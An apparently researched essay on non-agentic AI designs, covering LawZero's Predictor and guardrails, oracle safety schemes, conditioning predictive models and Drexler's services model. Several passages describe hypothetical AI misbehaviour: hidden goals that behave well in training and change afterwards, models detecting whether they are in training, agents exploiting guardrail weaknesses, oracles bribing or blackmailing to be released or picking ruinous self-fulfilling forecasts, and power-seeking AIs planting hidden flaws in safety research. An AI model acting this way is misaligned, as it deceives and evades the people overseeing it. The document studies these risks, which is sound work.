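The assumption about the guardrail matters because a thousand answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together add an unacceptable amount. In the paper, danger is also judged by the posterior rather than the truth, so an honest Predictor may approve a poisonous ingredient if none of the data show that it is poisonous. The paper treats this as a mistake outside the theorem, which also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or groups of Predictors that affect one another. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says the argument is "not an absolute guarantee".

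### How rare is a dangerous Predictor?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. Bengio compares this happening by chance to winning at Go by playing at random. If about one move in 100 is good enough, and a player needs about 100 such moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly allow 100 manipulative replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all of them.

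That figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which the authors say they use only for illustration. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in a million, among those with similar loss, had a fault that made it judge every manipulative reply harmless. All 10,000 errors would then occur together, and R_shell would be at least one in a million, no matter how many errors the harm required. The authors reply that a fault affecting many answers would make the Predictor less accurate and so move it to another band. This reply works well for broad faults, but a fault confined to one subject might hardly affect the loss.

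An appendix to the paper makes this weakness easier to see. It gives a sharper bound for each band, in which the dangerous share after training is at most *e* to the power of

K + M + log N − *d*Ψ.

Here *d* is roughly the number of questions on which Predictors in the band can differ, which is astronomically large, and Ψ measures how much each question adds to the rarity of danger. The other terms work against safety. K measures how well the things that steer training, such as the size of each correction, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. M allows for a random starting point that already favours them, and N is the number of different patterns of error that would do the harm. The paper predicts that K and log N will grow only with the number of errors the harm requires, which is tiny compared with *d*. But it acknowledges that Ψ could collapse if the harmful errors barely change the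 loss, and tries to prevent this by requiring that questions about harm make up at least a fixed share of the training.

Experiments could show that the paper is wrong. It suggests training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. If researchers found many, R_shell could not be small. Finding none would prove much less, since a search could easily miss something that occurs once in a billion networks. Researchers also can't generate accurate networks at random and count the dangerous ones, because random settings almost never give an accurate network. The paper suggests that sampling methods from statistical physics might help. To look for a large C_bad, it proposes checking whether, among equally accurate Predictors, anything visible to the training software predicts which are dangerous.

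### Goals hidden in the weights

A network might contain a process that pursues its own goal, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Such a process could answer ordinary questions well and give false answers only about the harms it aimed to cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound covers dangerous Predictors however they became dangerous. A hidden process would also have to keep its false harm estimates consistent, which training penalises, or reveal its goal in the reasons that the Explainer gives. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder.

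This reply turns a question about hidden goals into one about the size of C_bad, which might be large. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a network may have to search for good moves itself. If a general ability to plan helps with many kinds of prediction, training will favour networks that have it. Most of these networks may plan only to work out what other people will do. But if networks that can plan are dangerous more often than equally accurate ones that can't, training will raise the dangerous share even though it never rewards harm. The paper's argument that training has no direct reason to look for dangerous Predictors doesn't exclude this. In the paper's terms, this would be an accidental correlation, and its theorem needs such correlations to be weak.

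The one experiment on LawZero's research page used ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). While a model read a passage, researchers disturbed its internal activity at one sentence, either by blanking out some of the signals or by adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Qwen3-32B could name the kind without examples, and did so better when the disturbance was stronger.

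Developers have long blanked out signals during training, a technique called dropout, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could detect from its internal activity whether it is still in training. If a Predictor could do the same, a hidden process could behave well throughout training and change afterwards, so a low loss would be weaker evidence of honesty. The paper on the Predictor reports no experiments, and the research page lists no tests of a Predictor.

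### Knowledge without words

The "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it has learnt when that differs from what a person would say. Bengio proposes sorting the Predictor's answers into true, false and unknown. He doesn't claim that this solves the problem, and accepts that the Predictor may answer "unknown" about something it has in some sense worked out. He expects its confident answers to be right, given enough data and computing power. A guardrail can then treat "unknown" as a reason to block an action.

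Most questions about harm concern the future and have no certain answer, so he rephrases them as questions about probability. For example, "Will an accident happen next year?" becomes "Is the posterior probability of an accident next year between 0.90 and 0.95?" The second question has a definite answer, which the Predictor can in principle get right.

The Explainer helps a little, since it must put its reasons into ordinary language and the Predictor must judge each one. The paper concedes that a network could also hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, and falls back on the bound for those.

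Blocking whatever is unknown may also block too much. A guardrail that answered "unknown" to half of an agent's requests would be safe, but its owner would soon be tempted to switch it off. The promise about confident answers applies to the questions people typically ask, and a few rare questions may still get answers that are confident and wrong. Such errors are tolerable when a chemist is trying to understand a reaction, but much worse when an agent is trying to get something past the guardrail, because the agent has reason to look for them. The paper leaves such attacks for future work.

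### The missing relabelling software

The proposal specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. Much of the job looks manageable, because software can label nearly everything as a claim, with its source and date, and does so whenever it is in doubt. This also gives some protection against people who plant false documents, since a planted document is evidence only that somebody wrote it.

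It is harder to make sure that the Predictor learns what "X is true" means. It will see few plain facts about history or politics, and it might come to use the phrase for whatever most people would accept. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, he mentioned the risk that the meaning of such statements would drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but he could not completely rule it out and suggested special tests to detect it. The paper argues that a network that has to explain everything as simply as possible should learn the ordinary meaning, because one fact can explain many records. If a compound really is poisonous, that explains the laboratory results, the warnings in several languages and the hospital reports all at once.

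That argument seems good for subjects with plentiful measurements. But when a whole society has repeated the same mistake and few people have measured anything, "people believe X" may explain the records just as well as "X is true".

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that could detect the problem. The researchers gave language models examples of claims that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. A model that had learnt to recognise what sounds true would do badly. As pretraining went on, models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true, rather than steadily improving. Those models learnt from ordinary text, so the result isn't evidence against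 relabelling, but it shows that training on more text won't necessarily teach a network the difference.

### What it would cost

LawZero claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is right, a safer system can still have an alignment tax, meaning that making it safe takes extra time or money or reduces its performance. Developers would have to relabel an enormous amount of text. They would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human goals. Each hard question may then need several rounds of proposed reasons, and a guardrail adds further predictions for every action it checks.

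The paper argues that relabelling adds information to the text and removes none, so a Predictor could, in principle, learn as much as a language model of the same design trained on the same data with the same computing power. The paper doesn't test this, but it suggests a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would train an existing language model further by the proposed method and see whether it became safer and more accurate. That could provide evidence for the approach, though the resulting model would not be the system the paper describes.

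A more immediate problem is money. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that he hopes to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. A small, cheap Predictor therefore couldn't supervise the most capable agents, and LawZero would have to keep improving its Predictor as they improved.

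Critics also doubt that a system that never acts could match one that does. Scientists learn a lot by intervening, since a correlation alone often can't show which of two things causes the other. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system doesn't seek new information. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, it averages over them. But people can choose an experiment to decide between them, or the scaffold can gather information under fixed rules, and the results can go into the next dataset. The past data also include the results of millions of experiments.

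This may be enough for medicine. A company that wanted to know which of five drugs to test could ask the Predictor about all of them and run the trial itself. It would work less well for tasks that need thousands of quick attempts, each depending on the last, because having a person approve every step would slow them down badly. An automatic scaffold would remove the delay but bring back some of the agency the design was meant to avoid.

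### Back towards agents

LawZero plans to go beyond prediction, and its press release describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". Bengio and colleagues say that a scaffold combining an agent with a Predictor may be an agent as a whole, even though the Predictor isn't one. Their bound doesn't cover such a scaffold, and Carlsmith's warning about agents built from simpler modules applies to it.

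Such an agent could still be safer than an ordinary one. Its goals would be written in code that people can read, and it would have to submit each action to a Predictor with no stake in the result. That check helps only if the agent can't learn to fool the Predictor. Bengio told his audience that developers must design agents that won't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and that he had plans for how to do it. *AI Safety* recommends adding checks that are at least partly independent of the Predictor, so that one wrong forecast isn't enough to let a harmful action through.

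The first products will probably be guardrails. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate working versions in 2027, and that they will first be used to monitor other companies' AIs, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky. Used like this, the Predictor would make agents safer to run but would not replace them. A company that wanted to do without agents would have to ask the Predictor questions and leave people to act on the answers.

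## Is it safe to act on the answers of a superhuman oracle?

An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. It affects the world through the people who act on those answers.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control a superhuman oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Much of the early worry was about an oracle with goals of its own, which might use bribery, blackmail or a show of kindness to get someone to release it. An oracle without goals would not try that, but people could still come to harm by acting on its answers.

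### The "tool AI" debate

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that Yudkowsky's research group had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can ignore the suggestion, and the program has no goal that tricking him would serve.

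In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to people.

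Yudkowsky replied that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. An oracle might give you a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, for reasons nobody can follow. Scientists could still test the protein in the laboratory, but they couldn't test a plan for a whole economy that way.

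Developers might therefore reward the oracle for explanations that people understand, but this creates another problem. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and ends his life, which meets his original request because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

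A program that only calculates and displays results has no motive to deceive, as Karnofsky argues, but displaying an explanation becomes a kind of action once training selects explanations for their effect on the reader. His separation of calculating from acting is also hard to apply to a neural network, which has no line of code for acting that a programmer could delete. Karnofsky accepted that some routes to advanced AI, such as copying a human brain, might rule out a tool mode.

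### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an oracle announces the risk that a bank will fail this year. If the announced risk is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 30 per cent. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 98 per cent. An announcement of either 30 or 98 per cent would be correct.

Now suppose the developers penalise the oracle by its squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the oracle announces *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

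*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

A forecast of rain can't change *q*, so the oracle does best by announcing *p* = *q*, and squared error rewards honesty. But the announcement about the bank also determines *q*. Both correct announcements reduce the second term to zero, which leaves an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for announcing 0.3 and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for announcing 0.98. An oracle that maximises its reward for accuracy will therefore make the announcement that ruins the bank.

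The oracle has not lied, and it need not intend to harm the bank, because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than an uncertain year. An auditor would find nothing wrong with its record, since about 98 of every 100 banks to which it gave a 98 per cent risk of failure would fail.

The incentive exists because the reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid it by keeping such rewards out of the Predictor's training. Another approach is to reward only answers that nobody reads.

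### Scoring the answers nobody sees

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the oracle is an agent of unlimited intelligence that wants reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released. The paper proposes a counterfactual oracle.

1. Someone asks a question and the oracle writes an answer.
2. With some small probability, software hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure.
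3. After an erasure, the software waits to see what happens in the world, then scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, *o*),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, *o* is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as minus the squared error. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by frightening or persuading its readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in the case where the answer stays hidden.

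If the bank's risk is 30 per cent when nobody hears a forecast, an answer of 30 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.21. An answer of 98 per cent no longer causes a panic, so its expected penalty is 0.21 + 0.68², or about 0.67. The oracle now scores better by giving the harmless answer.

This safety makes the oracle harder to train. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if software hides 1 answer in 100, the developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. The software must also be able to score each answer. If the question is whether a treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure without having seen the forecast. People also cannot get around an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer, which brings back the original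 problem.

The method also produces a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 made-up companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if the predictions stayed hidden. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

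The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. A prediction of 10.5 for that company would have come true if published, but training didn't favor that prediction because it rewarded only hidden ones.

Whether this matters depends on the question. An official who asks how many people a flood will kill may want to know what would happen without a warning, so that he can decide whether to order an evacuation. But if he wants to know how many will die once he has read the answer, the counterfactual oracle gives him the wrong figure, because it predicts what would happen if he never read the answer.

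Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people think are safe, such as "yes" and "no". This leaves little room for a persuasive message. But developers score this oracle on what happens after people read its answer, so it could still ruin the bank, even if its list contained only "30 per cent" and "98 per cent".

The approach suits questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. It can also handle some questions that are hard to score. To learn which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

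Short answers are hard to combine safely. Suppose people trust messages of at most 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half the answer. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the combined message might be dangerous even if each half is harmless alone.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues against removing an oracle's influence, because people consult an oracle to act on its answer. He wants instead to remove the oracle's choice between several answers that would each come true if given.

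In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Their reaction would make a forecast of 10 per cent come true, but it would do the same for a forecast of 80 or 90 per cent. Whichever number the oracle reports, it is making a decision about her company on grounds she never gave it.

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

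C = { *f*(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here *f*(C′) is the probability of success if the oracle announces C′, which can be any part of C, including all or none of it. Whether readers take all, part or none of the answer seriously, the probability that results from their actions must be in the set, and the set must contain no other numbers. Several sets may satisfy the equation, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest one. The oracle has to report that one, so it can't choose among them.

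The procedure for finding the smallest set starts with the probability if the oracle refuses to answer. It adds the probability that would result from announcing that number, then the results of announcing any combination of the numbers found so far, and repeats until no new numbers appear. If refusing to answer leaves the bank with a 30 per cent risk, and announcing 30 per cent also leaves the risk at 30 per cent, the procedure stops at once and the oracle reports only that number.

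The answer for the founder is less clear. In Heitzig's calculation, she has a 40 per cent chance if the oracle refuses to answer. Announcing 40 per cent lowers her chance to about 31 per cent, and announcing each new result in turn moves it down towards 10. The smallest set runs from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few isolated points up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 per cent because the process never reaches them from 40. A more even-handed version includes each individual number that would come true if announced, but it runs from 10 to 90 per cent and so gives her very little information.

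People still have to decide which version to use, though they can do that in advance and in public. The oracle must also estimate what would follow from announcements it never makes, a harder problem that Heitzig leaves open. Each question yields evidence only about the announcement the oracle makes, so errors about the others could go uncorrected for a long time.

### Plans that are dangerous on paper

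People will also want plans from an oracle, and these may be dangerous even without self-fulfilling forecasts. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a plan powerful enough to be worth having is dangerous no matter who carries it out.

1. The most valuable plans achieve things that people don't know how to achieve.
2. To find one, an oracle must search a huge range of possible plans for those that would work despite obstacles, including opposition from other people.
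3. Because of instrumental convergence, many effective plans involve gaining resources and removing obstacles.
4. People can't reliably spot the harm in a plan that they don't fully understand, so they may carry it out themselves.

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about this argument, one speaker attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than to the AI that acts. Nate Soares made a related argument in 2023, that an AI which can reach difficult, distant targets must keep finding new routes when obstacles block the old ones, and that this behaviour is what he means by wanting something. If he is right, an oracle that can plan for the long term already has much of what makes an agent dangerous.

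How strong the argument looks depends on the goal. Suppose someone asks for a way to beat a chess grandmaster. Drugging the grandmaster might work, but a chess program will never suggest it, because the program searches only through moves on the board. The argument looks much stronger if someone asks for a way to take over the galaxy. A cure for cancer is somewhere in between, and the two sides disagree about where.

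*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) notes that AIs have solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need. If the same is true of medical research, an oracle might find a cure because it knows a lot of biology, without being able to plan a campaign against human opposition.

The risk also depends on how people phrase the question. "Which of these 10,000 molecules will bind to this protein?" can only be answered with molecules from the list, so the answer can't include a plan to gain power. An answer to "How can we end malaria?" could include plans to pressure governments, mislead the public or take control of supply chains. People could ask the narrower question and do the political planning themselves.

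An oracle's users could also inspect each plan and reject the bad ones. This works if they can see what a plan would do, or if they have a forecaster they trust to predict it. But the more a plan depends on influencing people, the less they can rely on their own approval of it. The argument about dangerous plans therefore seems much stronger for open-ended requests than for technical ones. Plans for medicine seem safer to act on for this reason, but some transition benefits, such as stopping a reckless developer, involve opponents who will fight back.

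Advice can also help the wrong person. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an attacker and a defender in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI gives both the same advice because it can't tell them apart. In almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily calculate the attacker's. So if the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, advice that always gives the defender her best strategy also lets the attacker work out his.

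An oracle's advice can stop being an advantage when both sides hear it. In a simple treasure hunt, a defender and her opponent each choose one of two places where the treasure might be. If only one of them chooses correctly, that player takes it all, and otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. The defender expects three-quarters if only she is told where it is, but only half if both are told.

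Some public advice can still be useful despite this result. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game in which revealing part of the truth helps only the defender. Much of medicine isn't a contest between people either, and the malaria parasite can't use published advice about a vaccine. The result applies best to subjects like computer security, where a list of weaknesses is useful to both attackers and defenders. Giving advice privately avoids the problem, but only if the oracle's owner knows whom to trust.

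### Research from a predicted expert

A pure predictor might also help with AI safety research. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines how. A user could write the title page of a paper on an unsolved safety problem, name an excellent researcher as the author, and let a language model predict the rest. Choosing the start of a document to get a useful continuation is called conditioning.

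Hubinger and colleagues think it is easier to train a system whose only aim is prediction than one with any other aim they know of. They worry most that the model may predict text written by another AI. If AIs will write most outstanding papers in the near future, an accurate predictor asked for one will write what an AI would write. If that AI is seeking power, it might propose a safety method with a hidden flaw, and an accurate prediction would include the flaw.

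Asking for better work can make this more likely, as the table shows with invented numbers. The second column gives the share of all papers that dangerous AIs write, and people write the rest. The next two columns give the chance that a paper by each kind of author is as good as the one requested. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a dangerous AI wrote the requested paper.

| Request | Share written by dangerous AIs | Human paper is this good | AI paper is this good | Chance that a dangerous AI wrote it |
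|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good paper, near future | 5% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 21% |
| Extraordinary paper, near future | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 98% |
| Extraordinary paper, when such AIs are very rare | 0.001% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1% |

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest conditions that make a human author likely. The user can date the paper to a time before powerful AIs, or describe a world in which AI progress has stopped. It also helps to ask for no more ability than the job needs.

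These precautions may fail when the requested work is too advanced. If a paper dated 2015 is far beyond anything people knew in 2015, the most likely explanation may be that the date is false. An accurate predictor would account for that and might still predict an AI author. Conditioning therefore looks most promising for work that capable people could have done with more time. That could include a lot of safety research, but someone would still have to check it.

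### When the questions ask themselves

A predictor can also become part of an agent without being changed. Suppose a user gives a scaffold the goal of getting a new vaccine into production. The scaffold prompts the predictor with "What would an expert do next?", carries out the answer, adds the result to a record, and prompts it again. If a supplier refuses to sell an ingredient, an expert would look for another supplier, so the predictor forecasts that step and the scaffold carries it out.

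None of these forecasts is meant to get the vaccine made. But the system as a whole makes plans, acts on them and finds ways round obstacles, so it is an agent. Some of Karnofsky's readers pointed out in 2012 that people could easily turn a tool into an agent.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes passive oracles from agentic ones. With a passive oracle, an outside program decides what to ask, what to do with each reply and when to stop, so people can read every question and answer. An agentic oracle runs this loop itself, and it can divide up the goal, use tools and revise its plan where the caller can't see. It may also cost less to run, because it can keep its notes instead of receiving them again with every question, and that saving would give developers a reason to accept seeing less of its work.

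Acting on the answers also makes mistakes more serious. When a passive oracle gives a bad reply, the user can usually just ask another question. But if the scaffold deletes the only copy of the trial data because the predictor forecast that an expert would do so, the data can't be recovered by asking again. Wang calls it "goal loss" when an action puts the goal out of reach and the system can't undo it.

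Even rare mistakes become likely over a long job. Suppose that at each step the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert would do something drastic. If the scaffold picks each action at random according to the forecast probabilities, the chance of at least one drastic action in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Always taking the most likely action would avoid these rare choices, but it wouldn't help if the predicted expert were dishonest.

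As the record grows, it may also look less like the work of a human expert. A person is unlikely to complete 1,000 steps without sleeping or making a typing error, so an accurate predictor might start to forecast what an AI would do. That brings back the risk that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

Replacing the scaffold with a person helps only if that person uses her own judgement. A chemist is still doing the planning if she asks which of five molecules looks most promising, tests it and decides what to investigate next. But if she keeps asking what an expert would do and follows each answer without question, she is doing the same job as the scaffold.

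## Can specialised systems deliver the benefits one field at a time?

A chemist who does her own planning can use a system with detailed knowledge of molecules and none of banks, elections or computer security. Such a system could far outperform any person in its field. If people could build one for every important field, they might get most of the main benefits of superintelligence without building a system that was good at everything.

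### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

The best-known narrow system in science is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the chain is inexpensive, but measuring the shape is slow because a laboratory has to make enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a sample and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail. After decades of such work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, only 35 per cent of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

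Researchers tried for years to calculate a protein's shape from physics, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains that this takes too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins. Evolution provides another source of evidence. Two amino acids can be far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. *Starting at Go* describes how software lines up related proteins and looks for these paired changes as clues to which parts touch. If somebody has already measured a related protein's shape, the software can use it as a starting point.

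AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that learnt from the archive how to combine these clues. It takes a sequence, predicts the position of the atoms, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It does not make plans or answer questions about anything else.

The evidence for its accuracy is unusually good because of a contest called CASP. Every two years, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out but not yet released, so research groups can't have trained on the answers. The groups typically have three weeks to send in predictions. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that the proteins the organisers choose are harder to predict than a random sample from the archive.

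*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 0.88 out of 1 on 96 of these targets in 2020. The score is the average of the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. For example, a prediction with shares of 70, 90, 95 and 97 per cent would score 0.88. AlphaFold 2's error in the backbone of the chain was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

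DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The predictions include nearly all human proteins, though only 58 per cent of their amino acids have positions that AlphaFold rates as confident. Biologists treat a prediction as a hypothesis. Someone who might once have spent a year working out a protein's shape can often start from a good guess and use that time to study what the protein does.

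AlphaFold has changed medicine much less. A chemist who knows a protein's shape can design a molecule to fit it, but she can't learn from the shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient. Phase 2 trials test that, and AI-discovered drugs have done no better than other drugs in those trials.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and the Protein Data Bank holds more than 50,000 known examples for human proteins alone. There is much less data on whether blocking a certain protein slows Alzheimer's disease. There may be only a handful of trials to learn from, or none, and each new one takes years. A narrow system built for that question would have to work from very little evidence or bring in knowledge from other fields.

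Weather forecasting resembles protein folding in this respect, since the records go back decades and every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. GraphCast, another DeepMind system, learnt from 39 years of records. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, report that it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading physics-based system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The European weather centre, which runs the physics-based system and had no reason to favour GraphCast, put its own learnt model into daily use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. Learnt models still depend on the older methods to estimate the current weather, from which each forecast starts.

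### Drexler's services

Curing a disease would take more than one superhuman forecaster and one superhuman protein predictor. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has the most developed account of how a large number of bounded systems might do it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people imagine advanced AI as a mind with goals because they model it on human decision-makers. He would rather start from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform.

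Research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it. That speeds up the creation of new AI systems, including ones that do research and development. Drexler's 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe the end point as a set of services covering nearly every task people want done, including building new services. He equates this last ability with general intelligence, which no single system has to have.

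Suppose a charity wants a treatment for a rare disease. One service reads the literature and suggests proteins to target, another predicts their shapes, and another designs molecules to fit. If no existing service can predict whether a molecule will damage the liver, a development service builds one that can. Each service does its job with limited resources and stops. The charity doesn't need an agent to run the project, though it can still buy one, since Drexler counts agents as one product among many.

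Shah writes in his summary of the model, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that AI could improve itself very rapidly in this way, and surpass people, before anyone had built a general agent. This matters for safety because people would then have superhuman services to help them when they had to deal with such an agent.

The main objection is that somebody has to connect the services' work. In the charity's project, a bad result from the liver test might mean that the chemists should change the molecule, or that the project should give up on that protein and go back to the literature. Whoever decides needs to understand each field well. Great discoveries also often come from connecting different fields. Biologists took 25 years to realise that CRISPR could be used to edit genes, and a set of services that each kept to its own subject might have taken just as long.

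Drexler answers that combining the work of specialised systems is just another task they can do. A broadly capable system can be made of narrower ones, some of which divide up a job, pass the pieces to other services and combine the results. This deals with the first objection but strengthens another. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) sketches his proposal with one service that supplies a model of the world, a second that plans and a third that decides. Once connected, these three services include all the parts of an agent, even though each has only a short-term goal, so Carlsmith's warning about agents made of simpler modules applies to them.

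According to the same paper, Drexler sees large collections of services as the main safety concern. But he thinks people can decide how to connect them. Several planning services can compete to produce proposals, others can criticise the proposals, and people can pick one and pay for one stage at a time, much as a city does when it commissions a bridge. The collection then does what an agent could do, but no part of it pursues the overall goal.

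It is less clear whether people would choose to work like that. An investor who wants software to make money unattended, by whatever means it finds, would not want anything like the bridge committee. Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, remained sceptical about many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In his *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Scott Alexander was more sympathetic and thought services could be easier to control, but misuse by malicious people remained a concern.

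Four years after the report, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, though language models were nothing like the technology he had expected. This difference matters more than he allows, because he had pictured many separate efforts building many services, whereas one language model can translate a contract, debug a program and suggest a molecule. Each job may be narrow, but the network doing it also contains knowledge of persuasion and computer security, and can use that knowledge if the job seems to call for it. Whether developers can remove it is a separate problem.

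### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft has adopted something close to the field-by-field plan, at least on paper. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a new superintelligence team in November 2025. Until then, the company's deal with OpenAI had limited what he could do, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

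Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, proposes systems built around particular problems, usually specific to one field, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He hopes they will bring "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. His leading example is medicine. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of the diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors, he says, reach about 20 per cent at best and order more expensive tests.

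The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the doctors in Microsoft's study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. It is also odd evidence for narrow AI, because MAI-DxO uses general language models to do a narrow task. It is a scaffold that has the models play the parts of a panel of doctors, and it got its best results with a model from OpenAI. Another of Suleyman's three examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported, doesn't even have a narrow task.

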